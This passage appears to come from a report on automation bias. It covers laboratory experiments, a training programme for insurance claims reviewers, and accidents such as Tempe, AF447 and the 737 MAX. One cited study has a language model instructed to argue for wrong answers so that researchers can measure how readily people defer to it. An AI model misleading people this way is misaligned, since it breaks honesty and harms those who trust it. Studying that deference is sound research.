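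*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. All the students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. The researchers then told them that the diagnostic aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students kept a record of the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so they knew what they had missed.

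The students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Among the students who had only been told that the aid could fail, 80% did not notice this fault before conditions in the cabin became extreme (an omission error), compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The groups were tiny, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The students who had experienced failures had also looked at more of the spacecraft's data while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

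When the aid missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% made an omission error). By then, the students who had received only a warning had experienced a missed alarm during the test and learned from it what the warning had not taught them. In a real control room, that first missed alarm might lead to an accident.

For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, a commission error. Whether they had experienced missed alarms in training made no difference. Learning that a system can miss faults does not seem to teach people that its diagnoses can also be wrong. Bahner and colleagues take this to mean that people judge each function of a system separately. An earlier experiment by the same group, which they summarise, supports this. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses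 more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the spacecraft more closely when the aid reported no fault.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested whether people make fewer commission errors, in which they follow an automated aid's wrong advice, after seeing the aid make a wrong diagnosis. Their 88 engineering students first had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 more correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. This misled 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%) and 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). The students who had seen it fail also looked at 97.4% of the data needed to check each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take detectably longer to do so.

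It made no detectable difference whether the aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one. After the early failure, students' trust in the aid recovered gradually, but it stayed below that of the other students until the aid failed for them too. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected operators to become careless gradually, skipping more checks after skipping one did no harm. Two hours may have been too short for that to happen.

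These results are consistent with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students made each kind of error even after encountering it in training. They contradict the review if its claim is that training makes no difference. The more defensible reading is that instruction alone does little, while encountering a particular kind of failure reduces errors of that kind. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise conclude that failures affect people more strongly than a record of reliable advice.

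The effect may well be smaller in a workplace. The participants were students doing one simulated task, and the researchers tested them within hours of the failure and did not retest them a month later. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations since the failure may behave much like one who never saw the system fail.

How commission errors happen matters for the design of training. In the 2010 experiment, 6 of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not checked all the relevant data. Another four had looked at everything but apparently had not taken it in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. The remaining student seems to have known that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A rule that operators must open every document before deciding would have caught the six incomplete checks, but not the four cases where students looked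 at the data without taking it in.

Skill at the task may also have helped students reject wrong diagnoses. Among students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before, 74% accepted one in the 2008 experiment and 20.4% did in the 2010 experiment, which admitted only people who had passed the manual test. The experiments differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence at best. But someone who cannot diagnose a fault probably could not recognise a wrong diagnosis.

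### Learning how reliable a system is

In the Berlin simulation, a wrong diagnosis soon becomes obvious because the repair fails and the alarm stays red. But in real jobs, many operators never find out whether the advice they accepted was right. For example, a recruiter who rejects a good candidate on a system's recommendation will probably never hear of that candidate again.

Jones and colleagues examined how much this matters. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some discussed the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was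 the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer to it.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% accepted the wrong answer | 21% accepted it |
| Students who did not | 38% accepted it | 48% accepted it |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that four wrong answers in a row made students without feedback warier. In a similar experiment, students without feedback rated a model as less accurate when it had made more errors, but they followed it just as readily. When a deployer asks operators how reliable they think a system is, they may therefore give a reasonable answer but not act on it.

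The 67% result is also a reason for caution, because these students had received feedback that only ever showed the model to be right. They then gave up correct answers of which they had been almost certain. A vendor's demonstration in which every recommendation is correct could lead a deployer's staff to do the same. Feedback also had a limited effect when people knew little about the question. On the last question of the first experiment, students felt unsure, and 61% of them still accepted the answer of a model that had been wrong all four times before.

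People can learn more from a longer series. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only the confidence it reported. The experiment had 50 trials with immediate feedback and took the median participant about nine minutes. The AI was right half the time. In one group the AI was overconfident, and participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. They had learned to discount the AI's confidence without rejecting all its advice.

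Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. Let *c* be the confidence the AI reports and *v* the person's own estimate of the chance that it is right. Then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give to its reported confidence. After each answer, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference. At the start, the average participant had a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so they judged an AI that reported 90% confidence about 89% likely to be right. If they adjust by a tenth of the difference each time, their estimate for the next answer given with 90% confidence rises by less than one point when the AI was right and falls to about 83% when it was wrong.

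People learn more from a confident error because it is more surprising, which fits the Berlin finding that failures have stronger effects than successes. The model also explains why people learn so little from experience without feedback, because a person who never sees the outcome has nothing to compare with *v*.

Operators need to see errors to learn from them. Participants in this experiment saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. An operator whose system is wrong 5% of the time would have to work through 500 cases, with feedback on each, to see as many. Training can present the same number in a day. But trainees may come to expect too many errors and reject good advice, so the trainer should tell them how often the system fails in ordinary work and include plenty of cases where it is right.

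Some habits are hard to correct, even with feedback. For one group, the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. After 30 trials with feedback, 44% of this group were still little better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence on longer education. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who study military technology and AI as part of their degree. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could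 change their answer.

The main results come from the easier trials, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and performance in practice. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

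The groups appeared equally likely to reject correct advice (44.4% and 45.1%), but these figures seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The number of trials used to calculate them is close to the total for all easier trials with AI advice. Participants who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would then count as having rejected its advice, so the experiment is poor evidence on under-reliance.

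West Point selects its students, so the cadets were not a random group. Compared with the public, they were more often male and more often studying science or engineering. They also took the test three years later, when many more people had used AI. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of it.

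The difference between the groups counts against the prediction that future officers are especially prone to automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues had treated as a serious possibility. As they acknowledge, the comparison cannot show that military education caused the difference. Testing the same cadets before and after a course, and comparing them with a group that takes the course later, would come much closer to showing this.

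### A programme for claims reviewers

The insurer in the earlier example had four reviewers, who together could properly review 300 claims a day at four minutes each. Suppose it sends them only the doubtful claims, on which its system is right 80% of the time. The system recommends paying or rejecting each claim and displays a warning if it finds conflicting documents. It can therefore fail in the two ways the Berlin students encountered, by giving a wrong recommendation or by failing to warn of a conflict. The training programme below takes a new reviewer about three days. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the parts that go beyond the experiments are based on judgement.

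On the first morning, the trainee decides 30 past claims from the files alone, without the AI system, and sees the right answer after each. Before going further, they should get about as many right as experienced reviewers do on the same claims. This follows the Berlin practice of testing manual skill before introducing the aid. The insurer can then also tell whether a later problem comes from the trainee's knowledge of claims or from how they use the system. Operators need regular practice without AI to keep this skill, and those who supervise a running process also need takeover drills.

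An hour or two is probably enough to teach trainees about the system if the content is specific. Trainees need to know which documents the system reads, what sets off a warning and what it ignores. They should see its accuracy on the insurer's own claims, broken down by type, and several real errors. They also need to know how to override it, who can switch it off and what happens then. A general explanation of how language models work can come later.

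On the second day, the trainee reviews 60 claims in three sets of 20, with the system switched on. Each set includes both wrong recommendations and missing warnings, because experiencing one kind of error did not protect the Berlin students against the other. The errors should be ones the system actually made, which the insurer can collect from a silent trial or from appeals. Invented errors may be easier to spot, or difficult in ways that real errors are not.

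The set also needs correct recommendations that look wrong. An experienced reviewer may believe that a claim filed a year late is never valid, even though the policy allows it after a long hospital stay. Without such cases, trainees could do well just by being suspicious.

The trainee records a first answer, sees the system's recommendation, gives a final answer and then learns the correct answer and which passage in the file settles it. For some claims, the trainee must also write down what the key document says before deciding, to guard against looking at it without taking it in.

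Trainers cannot rely on trainees to notice when the system has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI, then asked them to diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Diagnoses became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so students' sense of being influenced did not indicate whether the influence was good. At the end of each set, the insurer's trainer should therefore go through a list of the answers that the system led the trainee to correct and a list of the correct answers that it led them to abandon.

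As a test on the third day, the trainee reviews 50 new claims at the normal pace of four minutes each, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. The trainee gets no feedback until the end.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct recommendation | 30 | The system recommends paying a claim that the file supports | Accept |
| Correct recommendation that looks wrong | 10 | It recommends paying a late claim that an exception covers | Check the rule, then accept |
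| Wrong recommendation | 5 | It recommends rejecting a claim as late, but the postmark is in time | Override |
| Missing warning | 5 | It recommends payment without a warning, though the invoice predates the policy | Override |

To pass, the trainee must catch at least 8 of the 10 errors and overturn no more than 4 of the 40 correct recommendations. Both limits are necessary because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Since there are only five errors of each kind, nobody can pass by catching just one kind. A trainee who barely passes gets 44 of the 50 claims right, compared with 40 for the system alone.

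The pass mark has to depend on the system's accuracy. If reviewers saw all of the insurer's claims, on which the system is right 95% of the time, someone who caught 80% of errors could overturn at most about 4% of correct recommendations before adding more errors than they removed. Testing whether a reviewer stays within that limit would take many more than 40 correct cases.

A test with ten errors measures a reviewer's skill only roughly. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors in the long run would pass about 93% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about one time in twenty. But a reviewer who catches 80% would fail about a third of the time, so a trainee who fails should get more practice with the errors they missed and a second test with new claims. If most trainees miss the same error, the cause may be the display or the time allowed, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation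 Bias* traces automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users.

**Checking the programme.** The insurer can avoid the gap in the Pakistani trial by training people in two batches, choosing at random who goes first, and giving everyone the test before the second batch starts. With only four reviewers, this comparison would show little. A company with ten people in each batch could probably tell an 80% catch rate from a 50% one, though not from a 75% one.

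The experiments do not show how long the effect of training lasts. A reasonable start would be an 80-minute refresher every three months, with 20 claims, five of which contain errors. The insurer can lengthen the interval if catch rates stay steady and should shorten it if they fall. Each refresher must use new claims, since people will remember the old ones.

**Retraining after updates.** When the insurer compares a new version of the system with the old one on saved claims, the differences also show what reviewers need to relearn. If the new version makes the same kinds of error less often, a short note with the new figures may be enough. If it makes a new kind of error, reviewers should practise on examples of that error before they use the new version. The insurer should also remove training examples of errors that the new version no longer makes, or reviewers will keep overriding advice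 that is now sound.

An update that changes what a score means needs more care. Suppose a high number used to mean that a claim was suspicious and now means that it is probably valid. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, many people failed to learn a reversed signal even with feedback on every trial. The insurer would do better to keep the scale's old direction, or replace the number with words, than to rely on its reviewers to unlearn the old meaning.

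## Supervising automation over long periods and taking over from it

A claims reviewer makes a decision every few minutes, but someone who supervises an autopilot or a self-driving test car may have nothing to decide for an hour and then have only seconds to take over. In those seconds, they must notice that something is wrong, identify the problem and respond effectively. Long periods of passive monitoring make all of this harder, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

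### Why people stop watching

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline.

The classic demonstration with automation is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the system missed. The system caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between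 these two rates every ten minutes for the others.

Participants caught 82% of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability varied and 33% when it stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch did well whether or not reliability varied. This fits the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's later review that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention.

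Even at its better rate, the automation missed two faults every ten minutes, which no airline would accept. Real operators get far fewer reminders that their system can fail, so they may well do worse than these participants. The finding also poses a problem for deployers, who want to buy a system that performs steadily and cannot reasonably make an autopilot erratic to keep the pilot attentive.

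Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, suggest a way to avoid this for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network. The software would regularly send the sailor some cases that it could handle alone, so that the sailor's experience of the software varies. They have not tested the idea.

### A takeover measured in seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's software on a test in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*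 (2019). The distances in the table for the last three seconds are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to go | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | about 350 feet | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 3.9 | 243 feet | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane | Was still looking down as the SUV left a curve, where an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
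| 2.6 | about 160 feet | Reclassified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay put | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 | about 70 feet | Identified an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, with no alert | Was still looking down |
| 1.0 | about 60 feet | Continued to suppress braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | about 12 feet | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had not yet reacted |
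| 0.02 | about 1 foot | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

According to the NTSB, full braking from 44 mph would have stopped the SUV in 2.1 seconds, which works out to about 70 feet. When the operator looked up, the SUV was too close to the pedestrian to stop, even if the operator had reacted instantly. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The true margin was about a second longer, because the NTSB set aside the full 2.1 seconds for braking, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed.

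Anyone who saw a person in the road would have known to brake, but the operator did not notice the pedestrian in time, and the software did little to help. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not tell that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second suppression to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. The design relied on the operator during that second without alerting her to the hazard.

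In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers generally took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had experienced a takeover before. They were slower when they had been holding a device such as a phone. But a driver can take over quickly and still steer the wrong way, so takeover time alone is a poor measure of safety.

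### How Uber supervised its operators

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's ineffective supervision among the contributing factors. A camera in the SUV had filmed the operator throughout. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

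If the operator behaved this way on earlier trips, Uber could have seen it in her recordings, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked them. Uber had reason to check, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it made few spot checks, usually only after someone reported a problem.

More training would probably not have helped. The operator had completed a three-week programme that included practice with motorised dummies on a closed course, and she had since driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of knowledge as factors.

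About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until then, a second operator in the passenger seat had logged events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet that the driver could use, which allowed the company to run more cars. The change gave the driver another reason to look away from the road, and left nobody else in the car who might have objected to the driver using a phone.

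### Sudden return of control on Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 were paying attention when they had to take over from the automation, but they did not understand what was happening. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

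The engines worked and the controls responded to the end. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

Mode confusion may explain part of this. In the A330's normal mode, the flight computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. When the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to a mode without that protection. The cockpit displays showed the change through small symbols and a message that some protections were lost, but did not make clear which ones. The BEA thinks the pilot may have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which would have made the stall warning seem absurd.

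The flight director probably made things worse. It uses a pair of bars on the pilot's display to show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared and returned several times, possibly in a different mode each time, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch the flight director off, but neither co-pilot called for that procedure.

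Even the stall warning had a hidden condition: below a measured speed of 60 knots, the software treated the angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning, so it could stop while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, having missed the events that would have explained what he saw. The warning was sounding on and off, and his colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything.

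The BEA had to infer the pilots' beliefs from recordings of their words and actions, so its account of their confusion is partly conjecture. It had firmer evidence about their training. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, in exercises where they knew when to expect the warning.

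The investigators also criticised the emergency procedures for relying on a crew to first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the problem and find the right checklist. These pilots were so startled that they failed to steady the aircraft, which left them unable to do the rest.

### A function the pilots did not know about

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had less chance of understanding their aircraft. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. If the pilot corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

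On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few of these movements, and all 189 people aboard died. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction, according to Euronews (2019).

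The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. Those pilots noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly lowering its own nose, and the captain flipped two switches that cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail. When he turned them back on, the problem returned, so he turned them off again and the crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. The fault was therefore survivable, but this crew had to work out the solution in the air.

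In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unintended movement of the tail, correct it at once and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts about speed and altitude, at the same time. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and never matched what Boeing had assumed.

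MCAS also moved the tail in bursts of about ten seconds, while the memorised procedure was for a tail that kept moving. This may have made the fault harder to recognise, because each of the pilots' corrections seemed to work for a few seconds.

Before the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had issued a bulletin to pilots and the US aviation regulator had issued an emergency directive. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the two cut-out switches and seem to have used them after MCAS acted twice. But the aircraft still tended to dive, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before the crash, the electric motor was working again, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and the crash killed 157 people.

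The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had much more information than the Lion Air crew, but reading about a procedure had not prepared them for the physical effort it required or the alarms that came with it. The NTSB (2023) criticized Ethiopia's final report for paying too little attention to human performance, so the official account of the crew's decisions is incomplete.

An airline cannot train pilots for a function it does not know about. Before any system enters service, and after each update, the deployer should therefore ask the provider which functions the system can perform without a command. It should also ask what the operator will see, hear and feel when each one fails, and how to stop it.

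### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems with much the same automation. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. As CSET explains, a crew can identify each radar track by hand or let the software do it. The software can then pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

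Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for the Patriot missile system, because crews have little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three people.

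In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the target. Requiring a person's approval did not produce an independent check. The Army had trained its crews to react fast and trust the system, and they did so even in a mode designed to make them decide.

The Navy preferred human judgement. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even when AEGIS could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But people can also reject correct information. In 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

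These cases suggest that doctrine affects which mistakes are likely. The Army's approach encouraged commission errors, while the Navy's left more room to disregard a system that was right. The cases cannot show which service ran the lower risk, because they are few and 15 years apart, and the Navy manual appeared after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it does not show how that crew had trained.

A mode that suits one threat can be wrong for another. Automatic firing is easier to justify when the target is a missile that will arrive before anyone can study it than when it is an aircraft that might be friendly. A deployer should choose a mode for each kind of case and train people for what they must do in that mode.

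### Monitoring the person who monitors

Driver-assistance systems can steer and brake but still need a driver who constantly watches the road. Many now check whether the driver is watching, but the check has to measure the right thing and lead to a response. According to CSET, the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

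The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later NHTSA began investigating the update.

In October 2025 the regulator opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. One question is whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. If they did not, better monitoring of drivers would not solve the problem.

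After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. The exact delay matters. The operator in Tempe looked down about six seconds before the impact, so a chime after five seconds would have come too late. A chime after three seconds would have sounded with roughly 185 feet to go. She needed about 70 feet to stop, so she would have had about 1.7 seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and start braking, which is possible but tight.

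Driving more slowly gives the operator more time than a faster chime does. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, the SUV would have taken 6.6 seconds instead of 3.9 to cover the 243 feet that remained when it left the curve, and it could have stopped in about 23 feet.

The report to the supervisor may matter as much as the chime, because it shows the company patterns across trips and operators know that someone will see it. The NTSB said that Uber's new measures began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect. Uber also brought back the second operator, which restored some protection. But teams are prone to automation bias too, so each person needs a separate task. If the second operator only watches the same road, they may rely on the first to be watching it.

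### Shifts, breaks and rotation

Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed operators up to ten hours of driving and required a break after four and a half. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Neither rule would have made a difference in the crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

Limits of this kind deal with tiredness, but the lapses that Mackworth and the 1993 experiment found began within half an hour, in people who had no reason to be tired. Where two people are available, they could swap places every 20 to 30 minutes, so that each alternates between watching and more active work. This suggestion extrapolates from laboratory tasks, so a deployer should check it by comparing how many problems its operators catch early and late in a spell of watching.

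Frequent changes of operator have a drawback, because each new person has to learn the state of the process. The operators Bainbridge described came in early for this reason. A short overlap, in which the incoming person watches alongside the outgoing one, would serve the same purpose. It should also be clear who is in charge. The captain of Air France 447 went to rest without formally naming his relief or leaving specific instructions for the stormy region ahead. The BEA thinks this added to the strain on the less experienced co-pilot, who had implicitly become acting captain.

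A deployer can also reduce other demands when supervision matters most. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating a submarine crew's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, its recent manoeuvres and the number of nearby ships. When the load is high, the software would hold back minor alerts. They acknowledge that this could make sailors more complacent, so they would keep a record of every alert the software handled alone. Their thresholds, such as treating more than 15 nearby ships as a high load, are starting points and still need testing against real performance.

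### Clearer displays and less predictable drills

On Air France 447, the displays showed that the mode had changed but not what this meant for the aircraft. A message such as "the aircraft can now stall" would have been more useful to a startled pilot than a symbol with the same meaning. When an input fails, the display should also remove any guidance that depends on it, because operators may otherwise keep following that guidance.

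The same principle applies outside aviation. If a hospital's monitoring software loses its connection to the laboratory, the nurse needs a message that the software will no longer catch kidney failure, not just "data feed interrupted."

Simulator drills can prepare people for a takeover, but only if they resemble the real event. The BEA pointed out that trainees usually know more or less which failure is coming, so they practise the response without being surprised or having to work out which response they need. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness, since they presented the fault without its accompanying alarms.

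Some experimental evidence supports making drills unpredictable. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots in the same skills, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The group trained unpredictably did better in a surprise test. The groups were too small to estimate how large the benefit would be for an airline, but the result fits what happened on Air France 447.

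A useful drill would begin unannounced during a long, quiet session and combine the fault with the false readings and alarms it would cause in practice. Some drills should start with the supervisor out of the room, so that the team practises briefing someone who missed the beginning. The trainer should record when each person noticed the problem, when they correctly diagnosed it and when they first did something that helped. If a team notices the problem quickly but diagnoses it late, the displays may need more improvement than the team's training. Simulators cannot reproduce every failure, as the BEA also noted, so crews need a safe first action that works before they have a diagnosis. Pilots also need enough practice in flying by hand to carry out that action.

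### Stopping without a person

The surest way to avoid a failed takeover is for the system to reach a safe state by itself. The SUV in Tempe came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, the SUV avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

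Uber then changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together, and removed the one-second suppression. It reported no increase in false alarms, though only at speeds of up to 25 mph. At motorway speeds, a car that brakes hard for a shadow could be hit from behind, so a deployer has to test for false stops as carefully as for missed ones.

A remotely driven vehicle must be able to stop safely on its own, because the person driving it sees the road through cameras and cannot take over if the connection fails. Since December 2025, Germany has allowed companies to try out cars driven from a control centre on public roads in approved areas. The deployer should test the automatic stop by cutting the connection on a closed course before the vehicle is driven in traffic.

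## Keeping the skills that automation replaces

Many tasks cannot stop when the automation fails, so deployers plan for staff to go back to manual work. How well this works depends on the skill of the people on duty. Deployers usually write the plan when staff still do the task every day. Five years later the plan may be unchanged, although some staff have not done the task alone since and newer staff never have, a problem that Bainbridge described. Manual work during an outage is also harder than it was before automation, because every case needs a person at the same time.

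### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and losing confidence in it

Deskilling affects people who could once do the task. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with distinguishing it from "never-skilling", in which a person fails to develop an ability because AI does the work they would have learned from. People can also keep a skill but lose confidence in it, as some participants in the heart-sound trial did.

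A radiologist whose skills have faded probably needs a few weeks of practice, but one who never learned to read scans without the system needs the training that earlier radiologists had. Someone who has only lost confidence may need only to see their own unaided results. To tell these people apart, a deployer needs a record of how well each of them worked before the system arrived, but few deployers think to make one.

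### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, partly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen.

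*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. The centres installed AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the about three months before the installation with those done without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre after the installation.

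Before AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 0.0229, or 2.29 percentage points

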